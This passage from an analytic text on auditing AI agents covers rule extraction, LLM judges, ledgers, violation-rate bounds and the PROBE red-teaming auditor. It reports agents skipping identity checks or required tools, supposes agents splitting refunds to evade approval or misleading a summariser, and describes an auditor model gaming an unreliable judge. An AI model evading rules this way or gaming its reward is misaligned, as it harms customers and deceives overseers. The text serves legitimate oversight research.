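Language models can do part of the translation. In *LLM-Orchestrated Conformance Checking in Stroke Care Without Computer-Interpretable Guidelines*, Leonardi, Montani and colleagues (2026) used them in the neurological ward of Alessandria Hospital to extract patients' traces from discharge letters, find rules in a treatment guideline and turn those rules into executable scripts. The researchers then checked hundreds of traces against 50 rules, and more than 86% of the traces conformed.

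This shows the chain can run from end to end, but the 86% is hard to interpret because language models produced both the traces and the rules. If a doctor gave a treatment but left it out of the letter, the trace would wrongly show that the treatment was omitted. The check would also miss a real omission if a model made the rule too lenient.

In *Impact analysis of regulatory requirement changes on business process compliance*, Barrientos, Winter and Rinderle-Ma (2026) tested the translation on its own by having GPT-4.1 formalise requirements about emergency care, SIM cards and blood donation. Each formal requirement consisted of conditions, norms (obligations, permissions or prohibitions) and a period of validity. When compared with a version one of the researchers wrote, GPT-4.1's norms had F1 scores between 0.84 and 1, depending on the subject.

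The translations also varied between runs, even at temperature 0. Two translations of the same requirement differed in at most two elements in only 64% to 80% of pairs. Most differences were harmless, such as another label for the same activity or a redundant condition. But when the prompt didn't include the list of allowed patterns, the model often invented its own.

An auditor can have the model translate each rule only once, so that this variation affects only the draft. A person then corrects the draft, and the program applies the corrected version to every run. Two runs with the same events therefore still get the same verdict.

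### Extracting rules and judging runs with AgentPex

A reviewed translation works for R2 but not for R5, which has no adequate formula. AgentPex, the tool presented in *Willful Disobedience*, avoids formulas for most of its checks. One language model extracts rules from the agent's system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, and from the descriptions of its tools. Language models then judge each run against these rules. AgentPex produces six types of specification:

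| Specification | What it covers | Example from an airline agent |
|---|---|---|
| Output | what the agent writes and how | no subjective comments |
| Transition | order and combination of actions | no message to the customer together with a tool call |
| Forbidden edges | tool calls that must not follow each other | no cancellation after sending a certificate |
| Arguments | permitted values in tool calls | the payment method must be in the customer's profile |
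| Predicted plan | the tool calls that the task should require | look up the customer, then every reservation |
| Predicted final state | the data after a successful run | both duplicate reservations are cancelled |

The first four come from the operator's text, and the extracting model is prompted to include only what is explicit there. The last two are the model's own predictions about a particular task.

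The extraction isn't always convincing. The stated reason for the forbidden edge in the table is that a refund must follow verification, which hardly explains why a cancellation can't follow a certificate. The extractor is also instructed to extract only concrete, checkable rules, so it could leave out R5, which is explicit but not concrete. A run could then get full marks even though nothing had checked whether the refund was reasonable.

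Seven evaluators score each run from 0 to 100. Six correspond to the specifications, and the seventh checks whether the values in tool calls come from the conversation or are invented. The overall score is

S = min(lowest critical score, weighted average of all scores).

The output and predicted-plan evaluators are always critical and have a weight of 3. The transition and argument evaluators have a weight of 2. The final-state evaluator normally has a weight of 1 but becomes critical if the outcome is wrong.

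In the airline example, a customer called Sophia suspects that some of her seven reservations are duplicates. The agent looks them all up, finds the conflicts and cancels the two reservations she chooses. τ²-bench gives the run full marks because the database is in the right state. AgentPex gives it 85 and reports three kinds of fault:

- The agent made four minor stylistic mistakes, such as telling Sophia that her itinerary now made more sense, which counts as a subjective comment.
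- In four messages, it wrote to her and called a tool at the same time.
- It didn't look up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations.

The first two break written rules, though Sophia would hardly have minded. The third could matter more, since a cancellation can fail without an error message. But it only departs from a plan that a language model predicted. Although nobody at the airline prescribed that plan, using it as the standard raises the same problem as using a prescribed path.

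The formula can also give serious and trivial faults the same score. Suppose T2, the refund without approval, got 0 from the transition evaluator and full marks from all the others. Its overall score would still be about 85, the same as for Sophia's run, because the transition evaluator isn't critical. In practice, the predicted plan would probably include the approval, which would lower T2's score further, but the retailer would be relying on that prediction.

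### How many of the violations matter

The researchers applied AgentPex to 424 runs from τ²-bench in which three older models served telecom, retail and airline customers. AgentPex found violations in 48 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 58 perfectly scored runs. However, 449 of the 723 violations counted for Claude were messages sent together with a tool call, which breaks an explicit instruction but rarely affects the customer. The study doesn't report how many of the 48 runs would still contain a violation without this rule.

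Comparing the three models shows how misleading the totals can be:

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 57.6 | 62.6 | 62.9 |
| Transition score | 59.2 | 63.7 | 80.6 |
| Messages sent together with a tool call | 449 | 29 | 0 |
| Required identity checks skipped | 0 | 0 | 7 |

o4-mini has the highest overall score and by far the highest transition score, yet it is the only model that changed customers' accounts without verifying their identity. Seven such cases are surely worse than 449 badly timed messages. An operator choosing a model by its score would have picked the one that broke the equivalent of R1.

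Some violations also count twice. For example, the rule against combining messages with tool calls is about the order of actions, but the extractor may also list it as an output rule, so two evaluators deduct points for the same act. *Willful Disobedience* acknowledges this problem and warns of alert fatigue, where staff stop reading reports because most of them are trivial. The high share of runs with a violation is therefore good evidence that agents often ignore instructions, but we can't infer much from it about how often they do harm.

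### How reliable the judges are

The evaluators used GPT-5 mini at temperature 1, so their judgements could vary randomly, and they judged each run only once. The study therefore can't show how often a second judgement would have differed.

Human reviewers checked 15 of the judgements on output rules, all from the telecom runs. They agreed with all 13 reported violations, but with a sample this small, the true share of false reports could still be as high as about 20%. The reviewers also saw the judge's finding and score, which may have influenced them. Only two of the 15 judgements were of compliant runs, so the check provides almost no evidence about missed violations.

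The extraction got a similar check. Nine of ten sampled rules matched the system prompt, and the tenth was missing a condition. If R2 lost the words "above 500 euros", for example, every small refund without approval would count as a violation. A reverse check, from the prompts to the rules, found that the rules covered nine of ten sampled passages. The missing passage was about formatting.

The researchers also compared the output scores with the benchmark's results. Runs that failed the benchmark scored 57 on average, and runs that passed scored 70. AgentPex is meant to find faults that the outcome doesn't show, so this modest agreement doesn't count against it, but the comparison also can't establish that the faults are real. To establish that, people would have to label a large sample of runs without seeing the judge's answers.

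### When the rule changes

Suppose the agent pays a refund of 400 euros without approval on 20 June, and the retailer lowers the limit in R2 from 500 to 300 euros on 1 July. An auditor who checked the whole log against the current policy would report a violation, although the payment was allowed at the time. Step 5 therefore includes the dates, which Barrientos and colleagues also include in every formal requirement.

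The auditor then has to decide which date counts. For R2, the payment date is the most natural choice, because the payment activates the rule. A request that arrives on 30 June and leads to a payment on 1 July falls under the new limit, unless the retailer exempts open requests. If the retailer changes the notification deadline after a payment but before its notification, the old deadline should normally apply, because the obligation to notify arose under it.

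The agent may also be working from an outdated copy of the policy. If the retailer updates the system prompt only on 3 July, an unapproved payment of 400 euros on 2 July violates the policy even though the agent followed its instructions. The fault lies with whoever maintains the prompt. An auditor can discover this only if the log records which version of the prompt the agent had.

A rule change can leave an existing process too strict as well as too lax. In an example from Barrientos and colleagues, a nurse originally had to approve the discharge of patients over 65 at most 24 hours before they left. The new rule requires a doctor's approval, drops the 24-hour limit, and also covers patients with more than five medications. A hospital that kept its old procedure would be non-compliant because the wrong person approves, and over-compliant because it still enforces the old time limit.

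Over-compliance is easy to miss in an agent's log. If the retailer raises the limit to 1,000 euros and the agent still asks for approval of every 800-euro refund, R2 holds in every run. To notice this, the auditor would have to count the approvals that no rule required. Barrientos and colleagues' program distinguished the two kinds of deviation with F1 scores from 0.85 to 1, but they tested it on three process models, not on logs.

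Sometimes an organisation deliberately applies a new rule to old runs. The retailer might count how many of last year's refunds would have needed approval under the 300-euro limit, to estimate the managers' workload. Or it might discover a new kind of abuse and search for earlier cases. The results can be useful, though they are not violations of the policy in force at the time. However, when the agent acted, nobody knew which facts the later rule would need.

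### One record for many rules

In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) studied how to check stored agent runs against rules that arrive later. A language model, the writer, reads each run once and produces a ledger, a short factual account of what the agent did. The writer isn't shown the rules and is instructed not to judge the agent's actions. When a rule arrives, another model, the reader, uses only the ledger to check the run against it and gives the run a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

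The researchers wrote new rules for 900 stored runs from three benchmarks. Some rules forbade a single action, such as making a purchase, while others combined several facts. For example, one rule forbade emailing anyone whose address the user hadn't mentioned. For the main tests, scripts computed the correct answers from the tool results, without using a language model to judge violations.

The measure of accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a run that breaks the rule gets a higher suspicion score than one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table compares a small model (12 billion parameters) reading ledgers with the same model and a larger one (31 billion) rereading the full runs:

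| Rules | Small model, ledger | Small model, full run | Larger model, full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rules that combine several facts | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| One of these: no email to people the user didn't mention | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Another: payments of more than 100 dollars in total | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Across eight sets of rules, the small model did significantly better with ledgers than by rereading the original run on four, and about equally well on the other four. A ledger is a summary and adds no information, so the likely reason is that a small model loses track of details in a long run. Rereading worked about as well as ledgers when the researchers had the model list the relevant actions before deciding, but the model then had to repeat this work for every rule, while with a ledger it is done only once.

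The readers also responded to changes in the rules. One test paired rules with slightly edited versions that reversed the correct verdict, for example by moving a spending limit from one cent above the agent's largest purchase to one cent below it. The small model judged both versions correctly in 88% of pairs with ledgers and in 60% with full runs. The larger model did so in 92% of pairs with full runs.

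Ledgers save tokens only if the auditor checks more than one rule. On the longest runs, writing a ledger used about 32,000 tokens and each check of it about 2,100, compared with about 30,000 for rereading the run. Writing a ledger is therefore worthwhile if the number of checks k satisfies

k > 32,000 / (30,000 − 2,100) ≈ 1.15,

that is, from the second check onwards. Eight checks used 45,000 to 50,000 tokens with a ledger and 240,000 with rereading. If all the rules are available at once, an auditor can put them in a single request and reread the run once, which removes most of the advantage. The method is best suited to rules that arrive one at a time.

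It fails when the ledger leaves out what a later rule needs. The researchers found three such cases:

- In 159 runs where agents operated a computer, the evidence was often in long file contents and command outputs. The AUC was 0.77 with ledgers and 0.90 with full runs.
- On two rules about the content of messages, such as not passing on private information, ledgers trailed rereading by 0.13.
- In runs where the customer could also use tools, ledgers often didn't record who had acted, so the reader blamed the agent for the customer's actions.

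The second failure makes R5 harder to check, because the customer's reasons for wanting a refund are in the messages. R2 can also become impossible to check, because if a ledger records a refund without the 800 euros, an auditor can't tell whether the agent needed approval. One ledger format with fixed sections reduced ten purchases to a single line and lost the amounts. The free-form ledgers behind the results above did better, but they kept the recipient, amount or file together with its action in only 71% of 611 cases.

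Nagarajan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the original runs and having a person review them before any serious decision. They didn't test agents that try to mislead the writer. An agent that described an unapproved payment as routine might get that description into the ledger, and every later check would rely on it.

### Choosing between formal and judged checks

Anyone can repeat a formal check. If the retailer disputes a violation of R2, the auditor can rerun the formula and point to the payment and the missing approval. But the check covers only what somebody has formalised and labelled, and the C-Trace experiment showed that wrong labels produce wrong verdicts even when the formula is correct.

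A judged check can cover almost anything people can put into words, including tone, relevance and reasonableness. It can also accept both "yes, go ahead" and "please cancel it" as consent. However, the verdict may change with the model, the wording of the question or chance, and the judge's written explanation is weaker evidence than an event in a log. Cost and running time are smaller concerns, since AgentPex needed about two cents and 139 seconds per run.

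The obvious approach is to use a formal check wherever one is possible and a judge for the rest, and *Willful Disobedience* suggests this separation for future tools. AgentPex's results support it, since a few lines of code can detect its most frequent violation, a message that accompanies a tool call, without a judge. Results from Nagarajan and colleagues also support it. Where the log recorded the arguments of tool calls, a simple script that listed them led to better results than ledgers on rules about a single action (0.96 against 0.94). On rules that combined several facts, the script led to results no better than guessing.

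A language model and a formula can also check a rule together. For example, if the agent must never promise a refund before a manager approves it, the model can mark the messages that promise a refund, and the formula can check that each one comes after the approval. The model then only has to classify messages, and people can test how accurately it does this on a few hundred labelled ones.

For R5, the retailer can write down what makes a refund reasonable, such as the condition of the goods and the customer's history, and have several people judge the same sample of runs. If they often disagree, the rule is too vague for anyone to check reliably, and matching one of them does not make a language model's judgment correct.

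Even a good judge should mostly select cases for people to review. Suppose 1% of 10,000 refunds are unreasonable, and the judge detects 90% of these but also flags 5% of the others. It will flag 90 unreasonable refunds and 495 reasonable ones, so only about 15% of the flagged refunds will be unreasonable. Reviewing 585 refunds is far less work than reviewing 10,000, but treating them all as violations would be a serious mistake.

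### Keeping the wording and defeating the purpose

An agent can obey the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. It could split a large refund into smaller payments, obtain the manager's approval without mentioning that the customer never returned the coat, or send a notification too vague to tell the customer about the refund. In all three cases, the log contains the right events in the right order. A sceptic might conclude that formal checks are useless against a capable agent because it will find such gaps.

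No list of rules closes every gap. If the retailer applies the limit to the total refund for each order, the agent may still be able to spread a refund over several orders. But audits also find many simpler faults than deliberate avoidance. In *BABA-Bench*, the most common fault in otherwise successful runs was a missing permission, which a formal check detects. Each gap the retailer closes also forces an evasive agent into more elaborate behaviour, which is easier to notice.

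Avoidance often shows up across cases even when every trace passes. If refunds just below 500 euros suddenly become common, or many orders have two payments on the same day, the auditor has good reason to look closer. In the taxonomy of Grohs and colleagues, looking for such patterns is a tactical check because it needs the whole log.

A judge can also consider a rule's purpose directly if somebody has written it down, for example that a second person should look at every large loss. But a judge looking for evasion might mistake legitimate actions for it, such as making two payments to a customer who returned two items a week apart. An agent's plausible explanation might also persuade the judge that a real evasion was innocent.

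In 11 instances in *Willful Disobedience*, the agent did a calculation itself although its instructions required a calculator tool. In one, it correctly added $248 and $259 to get $507. The paper raises the question of whether such behaviour is a fault or a sensible shortcut. An auditor should record it as a violation, because the rule is there to prevent wrong sums, and the customer can't tell which sums are wrong. The violation is minor, though, and an operator who considers the calculator optional should say so in the prompt.

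If R2 refers to single payments and the agent splits a refund to avoid approval, the auditor should record R2 as satisfied and report the suspected avoidance separately. Calling the split a breach of R2 would mean applying a rule that the retailer never wrote. The retailer can then amend R2 from a stated date. Until then, the split payment may still violate R5, since dividing a refund just to escape a manager's attention seems unreasonable. R5 is hard to check, but it is worth keeping because a vague rule can cover conduct that nobody foresaw when writing the precise ones.

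## What an audit result shows about an agent

Suppose the retailer audits 300 runs of its refund agent and finds no violation. It could draw three conclusions, and each needs more evidence than the one before:

- **These runs broke no checked rule.** This is a claim about the past. It needs a complete log, correct labels and a correct translation of each rule.
- **The agent rarely breaks these rules.** This also covers runs that haven't happened yet. It needs enough runs, and a reason to think that future runs will resemble them.
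- **The agent is safe to deploy.** This also depends on harm that no rule mentions, and on how much damage a failure would do.

### How much 300 clean runs show

Suppose the agent breaks a rule with probability p in each run, independently of its other runs. The chance that n runs contain no violation is then (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, an auditor can rule out every value of p for which this chance is below 5%. The upper bound is therefore

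p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If an audit finds no violations in 300 runs, the upper bound on the agent's violation rate is about 1%. For an agent that handles 10,000 refunds a month, that result is still consistent with about 100 violations a month. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a violation.

The same formula gives the number of runs a test needs. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs needs about 298 runs for a 95% chance of appearing at least once. In 100 runs, it has a 37% chance of never appearing.

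Only runs where the rule applied count towards n. If 10 of the 300 runs contained a refund above 500 euros, the bound for R2 is 26%, so the agent might skip the approval for about one in four large refunds. R4 applies only after an unapproved payment, so a log without such payments can't show whether the agent would reverse one.

If the check catches only 90% of violations, the bound for 300 clean runs rises from 1% to 1.1%. An error of this size is realistic, since C-Trace missed up to 12% of some types of violation when it lost a tenth of its labels. This correction assumes that the check misses violations at random. If the check never recognises store credit as a payment, even a million clean runs would put no limit on how often the agent issues store credit without approval.

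### Why runs are not independent

Tests often repeat the same tasks. In *BABA-Bench*, each model went through 47 cases three times, or 141 runs in total. If a model had completed all of them without a violation, the formula would give a bound of 2.1%. But if the model always handles a given case the same way, the repetitions add no information, so only the 47 cases count and the bound is 6.2%.

Most agents are somewhere in between. A common approximation for the effective number of runs is

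n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of runs per case and ρ measures how similar they are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ρ = 0.5, the 141 runs are worth about 70, and the bound is 4.2%.

Live runs are related too, because they share a language model, a prompt and a set of tools. If the retailer drops the sentence about approvals from the prompt on 1 July, every large refund after that is at risk, even if the June log showed no violations. The cautious approach is to restart the count after each change of model, prompt or tools. This discards some useful evidence when the change is small, but the formula provides no way to work out how much of the old evidence still applies.

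The overall rate can also change while the agent stays the same. Suppose the agent skips the approval for 0.1% of ordinary large refunds, but for 5% of those where the customer insists the matter is urgent. If 1% of customers insist, the overall rate is 0.15%. If customers learn that insisting works and 30% do it, the rate rises to 1.6%.

The retailer can prepare for this by reporting separate rates for different kinds of request and recalculating the total when the mix changes. It can't calculate a rate for a kind of request that has never occurred. This is a particular problem with hostile users, who look for requests that the agent handles badly.

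### False alarms and the violation rate

A check with many false alarms makes the agent look worse than it is. Out of 10,000 refunds, the judge in the earlier example flagged 90 unreasonable ones and 495 reasonable ones. An auditor who treated the share of flagged refunds as the violation rate would report 5.9%, when the true rate is 1%.

An auditor who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

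true rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate).

With the judge's detection rate of 90% and false-positive rate of 5%, this gives the correct rate, (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 1%. But when violations are rare, the result is very sensitive to errors in the estimated false-positive rate. If the auditor believed the false-positive rate was 4% instead of 5%, the formula would give 2.2%. Measuring a false-positive rate to within one percentage point takes well over a thousand labelled examples.

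If people review all 585 flagged refunds, they can identify the false alarms but not the ten violations that the judge missed. To look for those, the auditor can have people review a random sample of the other 9,415 refunds. If they review 300 and find nothing wrong, the bound of 1% still allows about 94 missed violations, in addition to the 90 found among the flagged refunds.

### Testing every transaction in a financial audit

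Financial auditors have long worked from limited evidence, and they word their conclusions to reflect that. *Process Mining for Financial Auditing* (Jans and Eulerich, 2022) describes the aim of an external audit as reasonable assurance that the financial statements are free of material misstatement. "Reasonable" leaves room for undetected errors, and "material" excludes errors too small to matter. The opinion also covers only the statements, so a company with a clean opinion can still be badly run.

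Auditors rarely have time to trace every transaction to its origin, so they concentrate on the riskiest parts of the business and test the controls there. For example, they test whether an employee can get an invoice paid without an order that somebody else approved. The working assumption, according to Jans and Eulerich, is that financial data are accurate if the processes that generate them have enough controls and are under control. For the refund agent, the equivalent test is whether the payment service rejects unapproved refunds.

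With process mining, an auditor can check all recorded transactions instead of a sample. *The Benefits of Process Mining in Auditing*, an event page from the software vendor Fluxicon, contrasts a sample of 25 cases with all the cases from a year.

*A Field Study on the Use of Process Mining of Event Logs* (Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, 2014) applied process mining to procurement data from a global bank. It found payments without approval, breaches of the company's own procedures, and cases where one person performed steps that the rules require different people to perform. The bank's internal auditors had examined the same data by conventional means and detected none of these anomalies.

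*Internal Auditing and Process Mining*, an earlier working paper by Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, reports a similar analysis of 10,000 order lines from a European financial services firm. Eight sequences of activities covered 91% of them. Every payment came after an invoice with the same reference number, and the required signature and release always came from different people. But in 21 cases, the person who released the order also recorded the arrival of the goods. That person could approve an order for goods that never arrive and then record them as received. The firm's software didn't require different people to do these two tasks.

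A random sample of 25 of these order lines would have had a 5% chance of including any of the 21 cases. For a 95% chance, the auditors would have needed a sample of about 1,330. This is a strong argument for testing everything when violations are rare and a program can recognise them. However, the 21 cases were control failures, and the working paper doesn't report that any involved fraud. Jans and colleagues point out that process mining can't detect fraud that leaves no electronic trace.

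Complete data can still be ambiguous. Fluxicon's *Case Study* (2023) describes an audit of the City of Vienna's purchases in which about 7% of cases began with an invoice, and the order followed later. This indicated that some employees had bought things without prior authorisation. In another 1.4% of cases, the log contained only an order. The auditors thought somebody had cancelled these orders without documenting it, but they couldn't confirm this from the log.

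Testing everything also produces more exceptions than people can examine. Jans and Hosseinpour (2018), in *How active learning and process mining can act as Continuous Auditing catalyst*, warn that too many false alarms can incapacitate an audit department, and that checking only a sample of the exceptions undermines the advantage of testing all transactions. They propose that an auditor classify some exceptions and an algorithm learn from these decisions to classify the rest or mark them as uncertain. Laghmouch, Depaire and Jans (2024), in *Towards Full Population Testing in Auditing*, found that the auditor has to label fewer deviations when a larger share of them is worth noting. Auditing agents against a prescribed path may therefore require more labeling, since most of their deviations may be harmless lookups.

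Checking all of last year's runs removes sampling error from statements about last year, but the agent's behavior next year remains uncertain because those runs are only a sample of what it might do.

### Looking for violations with PROBE

An auditor can rerun an AI agent's task to see what the agent would have done under pressure, which nobody can do with a bank's purchases and the employees who made them. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play a customer and draw an agent into breaking its operator's policies.

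The agent worked for a simulated flight-booking service called SkyAssist. It had eight tools, four for looking things up and four for holding, booking, changing or cancelling flights. Its 20 policies included never booking flights to restricted destinations, getting the customer's confirmation before any change, and never revealing internal fare codes. The auditing model had access only to the conversation, as a customer would, while a separate checker examined the whole trace, including the tool calls.

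In one conversation, the auditor asked for a flight to a certain airport without saying where the journey would start. The agent correctly asked for the missing information, but it also called the search tool without the required field, an error a customer would not have noticed.

During training, the auditor received a larger reward for violations of more severe policies. The first violation of a policy in a conversation earned the full reward, the second earned half, and further ones earned nothing, which favored finding new kinds of violation. The auditor also received rewards for getting the agent to use more of its tools, for finding violations that had been rare so far, and for sounding like a real customer.

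Mishra and colleagues then gave each auditor 50 new conversations of up to eight turns. Their main measure is coverage:

coverage = (policies violated at least once in the 50 conversations) / 20.

In the original scoring, a language model judged compliance with four of the 20 policies. The deterministic scoring of the same conversations used ordinary programs to check all 20.

| Auditor | Original scoring | Deterministic scoring |
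|---|---|---|
| Fixed scripts | – | 5% |
| Untrained model, 30 billion parameters | 35% | 35% |
| The same model with example dialogues | – | 45% |
| Best trained models, 4 billion parameters | 60% | 55% |
| Fixed scripts written with knowledge of what triggers each violation | – | 55% |
| Simulated customer who just wants to book, 30 billion parameters | – | 60% |

Training clearly helped, since a small trained model found violations of 11 policies and a much larger untrained one found 7. In the last row, a simulated customer with no hostile intent found violations of one more policy than the best trained auditor, because it completed bookings and so reached a policy about disclosing fare conditions. A difference of one policy is within the variation between samples, but the result suggests that an auditor should first try realistic customers who complete their tasks.

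The deterministic scoring was necessary because the judge was inaccurate. Two of the researchers labelled 208 of its decisions by hand. The judge had caught 38 of 42 real violations, about 90%, like the hypothetical refund judge, but it had also flagged 121 of 165 compliant cases. Only 24% of its flags were correct overall, and none were correct for the confirmation policy, which is among the most severe.

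The auditor trained with one of the three methods learned to exploit these errors. The number of supposed confirmation violations rose from 133 to 302 during training, and the deterministic program verified none of them. A retailer that trained an auditor against an unreliable judge could get a growing list of violations that never happened.

### What coverage leaves out

Coverage measures how many policies an auditor got the agent to break at least once, not how often the agent misbehaves. A policy that the agent broke in one of 50 conversations counts as much as one that it broke in all 50. The auditor also chose its requests to provoke violations, so neither coverage nor the number of violations estimates what ordinary customers would experience.

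A policy without a violation is even harder to interpret, because the agent may have obeyed it or may never have been in a position to break it. In the 50 conversations with one of the trained auditors, the agent called its search tool 461 times but made only six holds, three bookings and no cancellations. In another conversation, the auditor repeatedly asked for eight seats to test the limit on passengers per booking. The agent never tried to book, so the conversation didn't show whether it would obey the limit.

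For the confirmation policy, the deterministic program found no unconfirmed change, but there were only nine holds and bookings to check. This is little evidence, because even if the nine were independent, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 28%.

Coverage is also hard to compare between agents. When Mishra and colleagues tested an agent with a different language model, Gemma, their trained auditor found violations of 8 policies instead of 11. Gemma may follow policies better, or the auditor may have been less suited to it. Gemma also made only 30 tool calls in 50 conversations, which left few opportunities to break the rules on tools. On τ-bench, with ten policies the researchers based on the benchmark's own rules, training the auditor raised the number of policies it found violated from two to three.

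PROBE is therefore better at showing that an agent can fail than at showing that it rarely does. A confirmed violation is solid evidence, and developers can turn it into a test for later versions. If the auditor finds nothing after they fix the fault, that is much weaker evidence, especially if the agent became safer only by using its tools less.

### Harm that no rule covers

Suppose the refund agent refuses every refund, whatever the reason for the request. Its runs satisfy R1 to R4 vacuously. They also satisfy R5, which requires refunds to be reasonable but doesn't cover refusals. The agent has a perfect record because the retailer wrote the rules to protect its own money.

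An agent can also break rules without doing harm. SkyAssist's policies require the agent to mention premium options and to recommend fares with a higher profit margin where appropriate. An agent that doesn't do this violates its policy, but its customers may be better off. Compliance and safety overlap to the extent that the rules forbid harm, but operators also write rules for other purposes.

Some harm is visible only across many runs. For example, an agent might refuse refunds more often to customers who write poor English. Each refusal could have a defensible explanation, so a rule applied to one case at a time would not detect the pattern.

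To discover such problems, the retailer needs other sources, such as complaints, decisions that staff later reversed, and comparisons between groups of customers. It can also have people read a random sample of runs without a checklist and note anything that worries them. If they read 300 runs and find no serious harm, the 1% bound applies again, but only to harm that a reader would recognise from the log. Once someone has described a new kind of harm, the retailer can write a rule for it and check the stored runs against that rule.

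Whether to deploy the agent also depends on how much harm a failure would do. Suppose two agents each have a violation rate of just under 1%. The first sometimes pays refunds without approval, but a manager would have approved most of them anyway, and the retailer can recover some of the others. The second sometimes sends medical records to the wrong patients. The audit results are the same, but only the first agent looks acceptable, and only if somebody would notice its failures becoming more frequent.

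### Reporting results by rule and severity

A single score does not show which policies an agent violated, how severe the violations were, or how reliably they were judged. In the experiments by Mishra and colleagues, one auditor caused 1,914 recorded violations per 100 conversations, and another caused 836 but covered more policies. For the best trained auditors, three policies accounted for 77% of the violations in the original scoring. Two of these, on mentioning premium options and suggesting a return flight, had the lowest severity. The third was the confirmation policy, for which the judge's alarms were unreliable.

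PROBE assigns each policy a severity of 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. These weights help in deciding what to look at first, but adding them up is a problem, as with AgentLTL's weighted score, because eight failures to mention an upgrade, at 0.5 each, would count as much as one booking to a restricted destination, at 4. It is better to sort the findings by severity and keep the results for each rule separate.

A report on 3,000 runs of the refund agent could look like this. The numbers are invented, and the bounds assume that the runs are independent and the check makes no errors.

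| Rule | Severity | Times it applied | Violations | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: identity check before payment | high | 2,400 | 0 | 0.12% |
| R2: approval above 500 euros | high | 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| R4: reversal of unapproved payments | high | 0 | – | none |
| R5: reasonable refunds | medium | 50 reviewed by people | 1 | 9.1% |
| R3: notification after payment | low | 2,400 | 24 | 1.4% |

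As a single score, 99.2% of the runs broke none of the rules R1 to R4. This score doesn't show that all the violations in the other 0.8% concern notifications, the least serious matter. It also omits that the evidence on approvals comes from only 60 refunds, and that nobody knows whether the agent would reverse an unapproved payment.

The table also shows where more testing would help most. To lower the bound for R2 to 1%, the retailer needs about 240 more large refunds without a violation. It could wait for them or send the agent simulated requests, including some from customers who claim to be in a hurry. If the payment service blocks unapproved refunds, the retailer can test that service instead of estimating how often the agent asks for approval.
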